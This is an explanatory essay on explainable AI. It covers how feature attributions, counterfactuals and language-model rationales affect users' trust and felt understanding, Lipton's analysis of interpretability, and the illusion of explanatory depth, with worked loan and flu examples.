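# How explanations of AI systems affect users' trust and sense of understanding

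## What counts as an explanation, and how understanding and trust are measured

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make AI systems and their outputs understandable to people. Modern AI models are hard to understand because nobody writes their rules by hand. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a large mathematical function until its outputs fit many past cases. The model may predict well, but even its developers usually cannot say in plain words why it favoured one loan applicant over another, and the applicant sees only the result. In the broad sense, an explanation is anything a designer shows or tells people to help them understand such a system or one of its outputs.

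Many designers expect users who read an explanation to understand the system. They expect this understanding to build trust and calm unease, and trust to help users make better use of the system. Lundberg and Lee, who devised one of the most popular explanation methods, expressed part of this idea at the start of *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), writing that correct interpretation of a model's output "engenders appropriate user trust" and supports understanding.

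Each step in this chain can fail separately. People may read an explanation and still misunderstand the system. They may understand it well and therefore distrust it, which is appropriate if the system is bad. They may trust it and still feel nervous, or trust it and accept its mistakes. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) warns that more explanatory material may make a system seem trustworthy without improving anyone's understanding. The paper connects this to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand something until they have to explain it.

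### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution was the most common type of explanation in the 97 papers with user studies that Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) surveyed in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*. Features are the pieces of information that a model takes as input, such as an applicant's income or credit history, and the attribution gives each one a score for its contribution to the output.

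A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the idea for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells them it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. They suggested offering several different counterfactuals, since the smallest change that would reverse a decision may not be the most helpful.

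A system can also show similar examples, such as three earlier borrowers with comparable finances and how their loans turned out. The choice of examples matters a great deal. Mueller and colleagues note that randomly chosen ones may not help at all.

Language models can also give explanations in ordinary prose. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes free-text rationales, which give reasons for an answer, from chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text a model produces before it answers. This step-by-step text is also called a reasoning trace.

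Finally, a designer can describe how the system works in general, including what data it learned from, which features usually matter, and where it tends to go wrong. This is a global explanation because it covers the model's behaviour as a whole. The other kinds are mostly local, meaning they explain a single output. Researchers also classify explanations by where they come from. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguishes transparency, which means understanding how a model works internally, from post-hoc explanation, which is an account of an output produced after the fact.

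### What a loan applicant can learn from a chart

Take a model that estimates the risk that a borrower will default. Its average prediction across all applicants is 30%. For one applicant it predicts 60%, and a feature-attribution chart accounts for the difference. A bad credit record adds 25 points, a low income adds 10, and owning property takes off 5:

30 + 25 + 10 − 5 = 60

The chart shows the applicant which feature counted most and whether each one raised or lowered the risk relative to the average. It doesn't show whether the model is accurate or fair, why a bad record weighs so heavily, or what level of risk the bank will accept. It also doesn't show what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed, so the applicant can't conclude from it that a higher income would remove 10 points and bring the risk down to 50%.

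SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, uses Shapley values, which in game theory divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. SHAP treats the features as the players. It measures how much the expected prediction changes when a feature's value becomes known, and averages that change over every order in which the values could be revealed. This average is the feature's contribution. The contributions always add up to the prediction, but very different models can produce the same ones.

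Suppose that a third of applicants have a bad record, half have a low income and half own property, with no correlation among the three. In model A the effects of the features simply add up. In model B, income matters only for people with a bad record. If model B's record information arrives first, the expected risk rises from 30% to 50%, and the low income then adds 15 points. If income arrives first, the risk rises only from 30% to 35%, and the bad record then adds 30. The averages are 25 points for the record and 10 for income, exactly as in model A. Property takes off 5 points in both. The two charts are identical, but the models respond differently to a change:

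| Applicant | Predicted risk, model A | Predicted risk, model B |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 60% | 60% |
| Same, with a higher income | 40% | 30% |
| Same, with a clean record | 22.5% | 15% |

If the bank lends below 35%, a higher income is enough in model B but not in model A. The applicant cannot tell from the chart which model the bank uses. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues built a loan-risk display with Shapley values, and in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021) they make the same general point that the simple scores hide how features interact.

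A counterfactual would answer the question about income but leave others open. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) lists four things a credit applicant might want to know: which features had the biggest impact, whether a present value helped or hurt, whether a higher value would raise the score, and what to change to reach a target. An attribution chart supports answers to the first two, while a counterfactual supports an answer only to the last, because a feature can be part of the smallest change that reaches the target without having weighed most in the original decision. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", meaning that they simplify by hiding complexity, but a reader needs to know some of the hidden details to interpret them correctly.

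The same difficulty arises with text. When a language model checks a claim against a passage of evidence, an attribution method can score each word separately. In Sun's example, the name "Rodney" occurs in both the claim and the evidence. Separate scores for the two occurrences cannot show that the match between them supported the verdict, so some newer methods score pairs or groups of words.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

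Suppose the bank replaces the chart with a language model's one-sentence explanation that the applicant's repayment history and modest earnings would make the instalments hard to meet. Most people would find this sensible, but that does not show that it describes what produced the 60%.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In the paper's example, one program makes decisions and a second, trained on explanations written by humans, writes a reason for each. The second program learns to write the kind of reasons people give, but nothing guarantees that they are connected to the first program's computation. The reverse is also possible.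 The model in Chromik and colleagues' display was a random forest, which combined the votes of a hundred decision trees. A printout of every tree would be perfectly faithful, but hardly any borrower could make sense of it.

Language models may lean towards plausibility because of how companies train them. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues argued that training on human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, could make explanations less faithful. They also argued that researchers had no agreed measure of faithfulness, and Sun's thesis, two years later, still treats the reliability of such measures as a research problem. Sun adds a third standard, utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goal, such as making a more accurate decision.

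Surveys of users can establish whether an explanation convinces them, but not whether it is faithful. Users cannot see the system's computation, so they cannot check the explanation against it.

### Measuring understanding

Subjective understanding is how well people say or feel they understand a system, and researchers measure it by asking them. Some have participants rate their agreement with a single statement, such as "I understand this decision algorithm". Chromik and colleagues used a seven-point scale and defined its levels. At 1, people think they can name the features the model uses and what it predicts. At 4, they think they know the relative importance of the features. At 7, they think they know the exact importance of individual values and how they interact.

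A single question is quick to ask, but Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) point out in *Perceived System Predictability* that researchers cannot estimate from it alone how closely the answers track what it is meant to measure. With several questions, the correlations among the answers provide some evidence. Their questionnaire measures how well users feel they can predict a system, using six statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

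Objective understanding is how well people do when someone tests them. The standard test is forward simulation, in which participants see a new case and predict what the model will output. What counts is agreement with the model, so a participant who correctly predicts a mistaken output scores a point. Rong and colleagues describe several variants:

- In relative simulation, participants pick the case to which the model will give the highest score.
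- In counterfactual simulation, they change the inputs until the model's output changes in a specified way.
- Feature queries ask which inputs the model uses, or whether raising one would raise the prediction.
- Failure prediction concentrates on cases in which the model is wrong, and tests whether people can see the error coming.

The narrower tasks are useful because nobody can simulate a very large model in their head. Scores also need to be compared with chance. Chromik and colleagues asked six forward-simulation questions with five answer bands each and two relative ones with three options each, so a participant guessing blindly would get about 1.9 of the eight right. A participant can also answer correctly despite misunderstanding the model. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) see promise in following prediction tasks with interviews, which can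 reveal the reasoning behind the predictions.

People can also misinterpret the explanation itself. The applicant who subtracts 10 points for a higher income has read every number on the chart correctly but drawn an inference the chart does not support. Rong and colleagues therefore separate understanding of the explanation from understanding of the model.

### Measuring trust and anxiety

Trust, as an attitude, is the belief that one can depend on a system. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Rong and colleagues found that some studies ask for agreement with one sentence, such as "I trust the system's recommendation", while others use an established questionnaire, most often Trust in Automation. Either way, the result is typically one score for the whole system. Researchers cannot tell from the questionnaire alone whether the system deserves a high score.

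Trait anxiety is a lasting disposition to be anxious, and state anxiety is what a person feels at a given moment, so the two need separate measurements. The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a widely used questionnaire, has twenty items for each. *The role of cognitive factors and personality traits*, a psychological study of illusory motion, describes the state items as asking how people feel "right now" and the trait items as asking how they feel "generally". Each item is scored from 1 to 4, so the total for each type of anxiety ranges from 20 to 80.

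There are also scales for anxiety about AI in particular. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* used a 21-item scale covering four themes: learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, becoming dependent on it or otherwise suffering its social effects, and finding humanlike machines frightening. These themes have little to do with any particular output, so a clear explanation of one diagnosis could calm a patient without changing the score much. In *AI anxiety*, Yang and Sundar distinguish the two kinds of anxiety, treating anxiety about AI as a trait and asking how it affects the state anxiety of people dealing with an AI doctor.

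### Measuring reliance

Reliance is acting on a system's output, and researchers can observe it directly by counting how often people accept the system's answers. Many studies report this agreement rate as "observed trust", but agreement may not reflect trust. People may have already reached the same answer themselves, or they may follow advice they don't much trust because they have nothing better. To help with the first problem, researchers can ask people for their own answers before showing them the system's.

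The more serious weakness of the agreement rate is that it does not account for whether the answers were right. Suppose a system answers ten yes-or-no questions and gets seven right. A user who accepts all ten answers has an agreement rate of 100% but ends with seven correct answers, no better than the system alone. A second user, who accepts the seven right answers and rejects the three wrong ones, ends with ten. Only the second user's trust is calibrated, meaning high where the system is right and low where it is wrong. Accepting wrong answers is overreliance, and Rong and colleagues call rejecting right ones undertrust.

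A user can also match their overall acceptance rate to the system's accuracy without being calibrated. Suppose a third user knows that the system is right 70% of the time and so accepts seven of the ten answers at random. On average, this user will accept 4.9 right answers and 2.1 wrong ones. Adding the 0.9 wrong answers they reject on average gives an expected final score of 5.8 out of ten, lower than that of the user who accepted everything. If an explanation then persuades the third user to accept nine answers instead of seven, whether it helped depends on how many of the extra two were right.

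## Lipton's analysis of interpretability

To test whether an explanation has made a system more interpretable, researchers first need to define "interpretable". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that most researchers who used the word had never defined it. The paper grew out of *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), an article he wrote for the website KDnuggets as a doctoral student. He presented the paper at a workshop in 2016, and *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, published a revised version in 2018.

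Lipton observed that papers regularly claimed a model was interpretable without defining the term or saying why the property mattered. Either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". Lipton settled on the second explanation because the papers gave different reasons for wanting interpretability and credited it to different features of a model. He thought the word covered several distinct ideas, and that a claim about interpretability meant little unless the writer specified which one.

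### Why people ask for interpretability

The analysis concerns supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. They then score the model on examples they held back. The score depends only on the model's predictions and the right answers. Lipton infers that people who see a good score and still ask for an interpretation want something the score leaves out.

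Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what a model is trained to do and what people want from it in use. A company that automates hiring wants productive employees, but it also wants its decisions to be ethical and legal. Nobody knows how to write legality as a formula for the training procedure to maximise, so the model learns to predict something simpler, and people hope to check the rest by looking at how it works. The revised text of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds the example of an image classifier whose training pictures contain no orange objects except basketballs. The classifier may learn to call every orange object a basketball and still score well, because the pictures held back for testing contain no other orange objects either.

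Lipton found five aims of interpretability in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. Trust is the hardest to define, so this section begins with the other four.

Researchers interested in causality want to learn about the world from a model. A simple regression might show a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, or between thalidomide and birth defects. But models are trained to find associations, whether or not they are causal, and an unmeasured factor could always be causing both variables. Researchers can reasonably hope that interpreting a model will suggest hypotheses, which scientists can then test.

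Transferability is a model's ability to work in conditions that differ from those in its training data. Lipton takes an example from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. One system learned readable rules, including one that said asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that produced the pattern.

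Ordinary testing could not have caught this, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model that learned the asthma rule scored better for it. The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while logistic regression, a simple statistical model, scored 0.77. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it. They could also have repaired the neural networks, but Caruana and colleagues explain that they rejected these models because they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned.

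Even so, reading the model only helped because somebody already knew that asthma is dangerous. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) praises the readable model for exposing the problem but criticises the repair. The original model estimated risk for patients who would get normal hospital care, but its users wanted to know what would happen to patients sent home. Changing the weights that look wrong does not make the model estimate the risk for patients sent home, and inspection will miss misleading weights that look plausible. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana notes that the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under existing care.

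The environment can also change because people respond to the model. Lipton points out that credit-seekers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, chose logistic regression partly because it considered the method interpretable. A scoring rule that people can read is also easier to game, though Lipton doesn't draw this connection.

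Informativeness matters when a person uses a model's output to make the final decision. Lipton compares this person to a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. The name of a conference answers her question, but it doesn't let her combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. Similarly, a diagnostic system that points to similar past cases gives a doctor useful information, even if it reveals nothing about how it works.

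Finally, people want automated decisions to be fair. Courts use software to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and a good accuracy score is little evidence that the predictions do not discriminate by race. Lipton discusses new European rules that seemed to give people the right to an explanation and the right to contest decisions. To be useful for that purpose, he argues, an explanation must rest on claims that could be shown to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are. For example, a loan applicant must be able to reply that the default on file belongs to somebody else, and have the bank reconsider. He finds that hardly any published work on interpretability deals with this.

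### What trust could mean

Many papers justified interpretability as a way to build trust. Lipton asks what trust would consist of, and the possible answers require quite different evidence.

If trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, then accuracy is enough, and interpretability, Lipton says, "would serve no purpose". For example, a bank can test a model that predicts loan defaults on several thousand past loans that weren't used to train it, and the result is just as informative if nobody can inspect how the model works. Lipton's conclusion is a little hasty, because the test supports confidence only about similar loans, and inspecting the model might reveal that next year's loans will be different. But this is a concern about transferability, and it is clearer to treat it as one than as a question of trust.

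Trust might instead be a feeling. A person may be more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding has no further use. Researchers have to ask people whether they feel at ease, for example with trust questionnaires, because tests of the model's accuracy don't measure this directly. Ease may be valuable in itself, for instance to a frightened patient, but a comforting false explanation could provide it just as well as a true one.

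Trust can also mean confidence that the model serves the real goal, when that differs from the training objective. Lipton's example is software that forecasts crime to help police chiefs decide where to send officers. It may predict recorded crime accurately and still repeat racial bias in the records. It may also reinforce that bias, because officers record more crime where the software sends them, and the new records then seem to justify the forecast. Measuring accuracy against police records cannot expose the problem, since the records themselves are biased. Lipton doesn't specify a test, but the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as surveys of crime victims or a comparison of districts with and without the forecasts. By reading the model, a reviewer could learn that it relies heavily on past arrests and therefore where to look for bias, but not how much harm the forecasts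 do.

The last possibility is that people trust a model when they are comfortable handing over control to it. This depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose a doctor and a model each diagnose 90 out of 100 patients correctly. If both misdiagnose the same ten patients, the hospital can leave the diagnoses to the model, because the doctor would not have corrected any of its mistakes. If the doctor would have diagnosed the model's ten failures correctly, the model is just as accurate, but there is a good reason to keep the doctor involved, because someone who knew when to overrule the model could get all 100 right. Judging whether to trust a model in this sense therefore requires comparing human and machine errors case by case. Oddly, by this standard a model is more trustworthy if it makes the same mistakes as people. If judges and a sentencing model are too harsh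 on the same defendants, handing over control makes the sentences no worse, but they are still unjust.

A questionnaire item such as "I trust the system's recommendation" does not specify which of these kinds of trust to rate. One respondent may rate how accurate they believe the system is, while another rates how comfortable they feel with it. An explanation could change one answer without changing the other.

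### Transparency

Lipton found that the features said to make models interpretable varied as much as the aims of interpretability. He sorts these features into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what other information people can get from it. Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts or the procedure used to train it.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A short list of rules easily meets this definition. For decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, the size of the whole model and the work needed for one prediction can differ greatly. A tree twenty questions deep can have more than a million endpoints, too many for anyone to take in, yet a person can follow a single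 case through it in twenty steps. What counts as reasonable time is subjective, but only within limits, because human capacity is limited. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently simulatable, since a huge tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. For example, a branch of a decision tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model whose inputs are anonymous or heavily processed fails this test however small it is. *Interpretability in ML*, an essay that tries out Lipton's categories, illustrates this with small decision trees that recognise images of digits. One tree used features that people understand, such as the number of corners. Another, only three questions deep, used the brightness of individual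 pixels. The pixel tree was right about half the time, which was much better than the other tree with the same number of branches. Although anyone can simulate the pixel tree in three steps, nobody can explain why it uses those particular pixels.

Algorithmic transparency means understanding the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution, even on data they have not yet seen. They had no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of simple calculations. This kind of transparency could reassure an engineer who has to retrain a model automatically every night. In his KDnuggets article, Lipton remarked that people outside the field do not usually have this in mind, since they want to know about the model and not the algorithm that produced it.

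Human beings, he adds, have none of these forms of transparency.

### Post-hoc explanation

If people are interpretable at all, it is because they can explain a decision after making it. Lipton notes that they may decide by one process and explain by another. The four kinds of post-hoc methods he describes for machines have the same weakness, but developers can add them to an accurate model without simplifying it.

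Text explanations give reasons in words. In one system Lipton discusses, one model chose actions in a game, and a second, trained on explanations from human players, translated the first model's internal state into advice. As with the pair of programs in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, the advice could be plausible without being faithful.

Visualisations show what a model has learned. Some methods draw a map that places items close together if the model represents them similarly. Others change an image step by step to activate chosen parts of a network more strongly. When researchers did this with a network that had probably been trained on many animal photographs, dog faces appeared all over the image.

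Local explanations include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture where a small change would most affect the output. Changing one pixel may produce a very different map. Another method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour near one case. The later text of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* is sceptical of LIME because its main attraction is that it works on models for which nobody can calculate a saliency map, yet people mostly apply it to models for which they can. For images, the result also depends on how the user divides the picture into patches, and nobody can say which division is correct without a defined objective.

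Explanations by example show the cases that the model treats as most similar, much as doctors cite case studies to justify a treatment.

In the revised text, Lipton also complains more generally that discussions of text and visual explanations focus on their form and appeal but offer no standard for judging whether they are correct. Some researchers avoided this problem by asking people which explanations they preferred.

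### Are linear models more interpretable than deep networks?

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Lipton argues that such models are not *strictly* more interpretable than deep networks, meaning that they are not more interpretable under every definition. Many researchers had assumed that linear models were interpretable and deep networks were not. Linear models do have more algorithmic transparency. With thousands of features, however, they are no longer simulatable, and they often need heavily processed features to match a deep network's accuracy, which makes them less decomposable. In Lipton's own work on hospital records, linear models performed nearly as well as a neural network only when they used such features.

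He also warns that weights can look more meaningful than they are. A model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. He gives no figures, but some invented ones show how this happens. Suppose that 2,000 people fall into these groups:

| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people | 800 people, 25% catch flu | 200 people, 30% catch flu |
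| Everyone else | 200 people, 5% catch flu | 800 people, 10% catch flu |
| Both groups together | 1,000 people, 21% catch flu | 1,000 people, 14% catch flu |

In both groups, vaccinated people have a risk 5 percentage points lower. But vulnerable people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu, so vaccinated people as a whole fall ill more often. A linear model that knows who is vulnerable fits the data exactly, with vulnerability and vaccination each counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

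risk in % = 10 + 20 × vulnerable − 5 × vaccinated

Without the vulnerability feature, the best fit is:

risk in % = 14 + 7 × vaccinated

Anyone can read the second equation, and someone who takes the 7 for the effect of the vaccine will conclude that it causes flu.

The philosopher Tim Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, rejects this objection by distinguishing understanding a model from using the model to understand the world. The second equation shows clearly what the model computes, and is misleading only as a guide to vaccines. Räz also responds to the point about size, arguing that a large number of inputs makes every kind of model harder to understand, not just linear ones. Linear models have advantages, since each feature contributes separately and a given change in a feature always has the same effect on the output.

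Räz is right about what the example shows, but his distinction doesn't solve the problem. A bank's auditor can use the weights to learn what the model will do, but a doctor can't use them to decide whether to vaccinate. Learning about causes was one reason people wanted interpretable models. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) reports a related difficulty from an experiment with mortality data in which the outcome depended only on age and body mass index. When the relationship was even moderately curved, a linear model also began to use irrelevant features. A more complex model, built from many decision trees, fitted the curve and better identified the relevant features.

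Lipton's claim holds, but it is modest. It undermines the assumption that all linear models are interpretable, but does not justify replacing a linear model of ten familiar features with a deep network. Lipton conceded in a KDnuggets article that networks may be harder to understand when there are few features.

### The warning about placating people

Lipton concludes that anyone who claims a model is transparent should say in which sense and show it directly, and that those who offer post-hoc explanations should state their purpose and provide evidence that they achieve it.

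He is especially wary of explanations "optimized to placate subjective demands". Suppose a company tests several styles of explanation and keeps the one customers rate highest. If customers find a misleading style more satisfying, the company will keep it, even if nobody there intended to deceive anyone. Lipton sees the same problem in college admissions, where appeals to "leadership" or "originality" have often disguised racial or gender discrimination. An admissions officer may sincerely believe the stated reason.

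The danger depends on whether people's preferences diverge from the truth, and some evidence suggests they do. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019) adopts Lipton's categories and extends them to other kinds of AI. It also cites psychological findings that people judge an explanation more by its usefulness and relevance than by how likely its stated cause is to be true, and that they favour simple explanations over more probable ones.

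Lipton also warns that developers might win doctors' trust with a simple model and, in doing so, deny patients a more accurate one. Before they give up accuracy, he says, they should make sure that the demand for transparency is justified and not just an institutional prejudice against new methods.

### Responses to the paper

In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), Lipton complained that researchers constantly invoked doctors who would reject an unexplained diagnosis, but seldom asked real doctors what they wanted. He also noted that some demands might be impossible to meet. If people insist that whoever decides on loans must know what a loan is, no explanation method can help a model that has only learned to match inputs to outputs. Lipton rejected the argument that machines need not explain themselves because people can't either. People can lie, and their explanations are incomplete,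 but people still ask for reasons and find them useful.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, accept the criticism and propose that researchers set narrower goals. They compare explanation methods to medical tests such as X-rays, which can reveal a broken bone but don't enable a doctor to "understand" a patient's health. Similarly, a developer should replace a vague aim such as debugging with a precise question, such as whether a vision model recognises tennis rackets by the people holding them. Researchers can then test whether a given method detects that fault. This meets Lipton's demand for a stated objective and evidence, but it abandons "trust" as something that an explanation method could deliver on its own.

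Several philosophers have tried to supply the missing definition. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that complexity never makes a thing less explainable. A valid deduction remains valid when it has a thousand premises, and an account of a network's output in terms of all its calculations is still an explanation, even if it is hard to understand. They define interpretation as the process of turning an explanation into a more understandable one. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find this definition artificial, because computer scientists who want interpretability want to understand the model and do not usually have an explanation they wish to simplify. Beisbart and Räz would therefore define interpretability in terms of understanding. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* does the same, and adds that the people affected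 by a system's decisions must be among those able to understand it.

That moves the difficulty to the word "understanding", where it may be more manageable. Räz suggests that people understand a model to the extent that they can, for example, see how changing the input changes the output, or anticipate its behaviour without calculating. Researchers can test such abilities, and forward simulation comes close to doing so. But when Räz examined four types of model that experts consider interpretable, he could say clearly what made each type understandable, but found that no single property accounted for all four. This supports Lipton's view that "interpretability" covers several ideas.

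In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) examines what Lipton assumes about reality. The categories come from structuralism, a family of views in the philosophy of science about whether the patterns that theories describe exist in nature. Culcu classes Lipton's paper as "structural idealism", the view that people impose these patterns on experience for their own purposes. The main evidence is Lipton's statement that interpretations serve goals which people care about but struggle to model formally. But that statement is about why people want interpretations, so someone could agree with it and still believe that neural networks discover real patterns in the world. The study covers only five papers, which Culcu classified without a second reader to check the results.

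### What the paper leaves out

Lipton deliberately limited his analysis to supervised learning. He thought that systems that learn by acting could address some of the aims of interpretability, since they can find out what their actions cause. But these systems also need a numerical goal, and nobody has one for fairness.

Lipton wrote before language models could explain themselves in conversation. In the text explanations he knew, a separate model described the decision after it was made. A modern language model does both jobs. Its reasoning trace comes before the answer and may influence it, so the trace is not strictly post-hoc, but it does not show the model's mechanism either. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such self-explanations are hard to trust without an outside check. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic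 Interpretability* (2025) is more hopeful, and proposes that models should help teach people about the models themselves. Research on the mechanism has advanced since 2016, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it still yields only partial explanations of relatively simple processes.

According to *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), "interpretability" traditionally means understanding a model's inner workings directly, while "explainability" means using secondary methods on models too complex for that. This is close to Lipton's division between transparency and post-hoc explanation, although Beisbart and Räz found no agreement on a systematic distinction between "interpretability" and "explainability".

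The paper also contains no data from users. Lipton suggests that people may feel more at ease with a model they understand and that plausible explanations may mislead them, but he did not test how often either happens.

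## Why explanations make people feel that they understand

An explanation can mislead people without containing anything false, because feeling that one understands something is weak evidence that one does. The best-known demonstration is *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people about zippers and can openers, but the causes they proposed for the illusion apply fairly directly to someone reading an explanation of an AI system.

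### The experiments

Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items. Next they wrote explanations of four of the items, each as a causal chain of steps (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024, *Understanding, fast and shallow*). After each explanation they rated their understanding again. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) describes the remaining steps, in which participants answered a question that experts considered central to understanding the item and gave another rating. They then read a short expert explanation and rated once more how much they had known at the start. Ratings dropped throughout the procedure, and many participants were shocked by their own ignorance.

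Later researchers used two of the studies to calculate that the drop was 0.49 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, this means about 69% of the first ratings were higher than the average later one. The first participants were Yale students, according to *The illusion of understanding* (2015) on the science blog Skeptophilia, and Rozenblit and Keil then tested a less educated group. When they warned people that a test was coming, the drop shrank but did not disappear. Other researchers have since found the illusion in children and experts, and for political policies as well as devices.

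General overconfidence doesn't explain the results, because people judged their knowledge of facts, film plots and procedures much more accurately. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, summarise the illusion as absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and narratives. The illusion doesn't seem to affect knowledge of capital cities, as Meyers et al. (2023) note in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. That makes sense, since anyone who can't name the capital of Australia will notice as soon as they try.

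Another possibility is that people misread the first question. "How does a ballpoint pen work?" could mean "how do you use one?", and most people can answer that. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) reviews an experiment in which ratings dropped less when researchers asked how the *parts* of a pen enable it to work. In another, people lowered their ratings after explaining how a political policy would work, but not after listing reasons for it. Some of the illusion probably comes from confusing knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. But Rozenblit and Keil had shown their participants a detailed explanation of a ballpoint pen before the first rating, so anyone who still rated the wrong kind of understanding was misjudging their own knowledge, not just misreading the question.

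### The causes, applied to AI explanations

Rozenblit and Keil suggested four causes. The applications to AI below are inferences from their account. They use the example of the loan applicant whose chart breaks down a predicted 60% risk of default.

People confuse what they can see with what they know. Someone looking at a bicycle can work out from the pedals and chain how it moves, and may not realise how little of this they could reproduce from memory. Similarly, the loan applicant looking at the chart can read off how much each feature counted, and may feel that they know how the model works. But they know only the numbers for one case, as they would discover if they had to advise a friend with different finances.

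The evidence for this cause is mixed. Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding higher for devices with a larger share of visible parts, but such devices also tend to have fewer parts. Zemla and Corral avoided this problem by showing 329 students the same 41 devices, either whole or with their parts exposed. Students who saw the whole devices rated their understanding at 5.37 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.22 for those who saw the parts. Ratings were higher for the whole version of 40 devices and almost the same for both versions of the spray bottle. Seeing the parts apparently reminded students of what they couldn't explain. If this holds for AI, a diagram of a model's layers might make users feel that they understand less than a tidy screen with a single answer would, even though the diagram shows more of the mechanism.

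People also confuse levels of explanation. Knowing that the brakes stop a car can give drivers the false impression that they also know how the brake lines and pads work. A sentence such as "the model considered your repayment history" has the same effect. The applicant learns what information the model used, but not how the model turns late payments into percentage points.

A third cause is that people rarely know what a complete explanation would look like. People know when they have all the digits of a phone number, but nobody can say in advance how many steps an explanation of how a toilet or a loan model works should have. The psychologist Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that even scientific explanations are always incomplete, because events have many causes that depend on further conditions. An applicant whose chart adds up to 60% has particular reason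 to think that nothing is missing. The chart leaves out how features interact, but an applicant who doesn't know that features can interact won't notice the omission.

Finally, people seldom have to give explanations, so they have little experience of failing at it. Most users of an AI system read the explanation and move on. They don't discover any misunderstanding unless they try to predict the next output or tell somebody else how the system works. For this reason, Chromik and colleagues tested readers of AI explanations with a version of Rozenblit and Keil's procedure.

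Rozenblit and Keil's participants overrated their understanding before they received any explanation, whereas users of explainable AI have just read one. Expert explanations did correct the participants at the end of the original procedure, but by then they had already struggled to write their own. People who simply receive an explanation seem especially prone to overestimate what they have understood, according to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, because they assume that understanding what they can observe means understanding the mechanism behind it.

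Material that explains almost nothing can also make people feel that they understand. Zemla and Corral describe a study in which people watched a video of a pilot landing a plane and became more confident that they could land one safely. A professional pilot called the video "100% useless". In another study, people felt they understood findings about the brain better when they saw brain images than when they saw the same information in a bar graph. A heat map laid over an X-ray could plausibly have the same effect.

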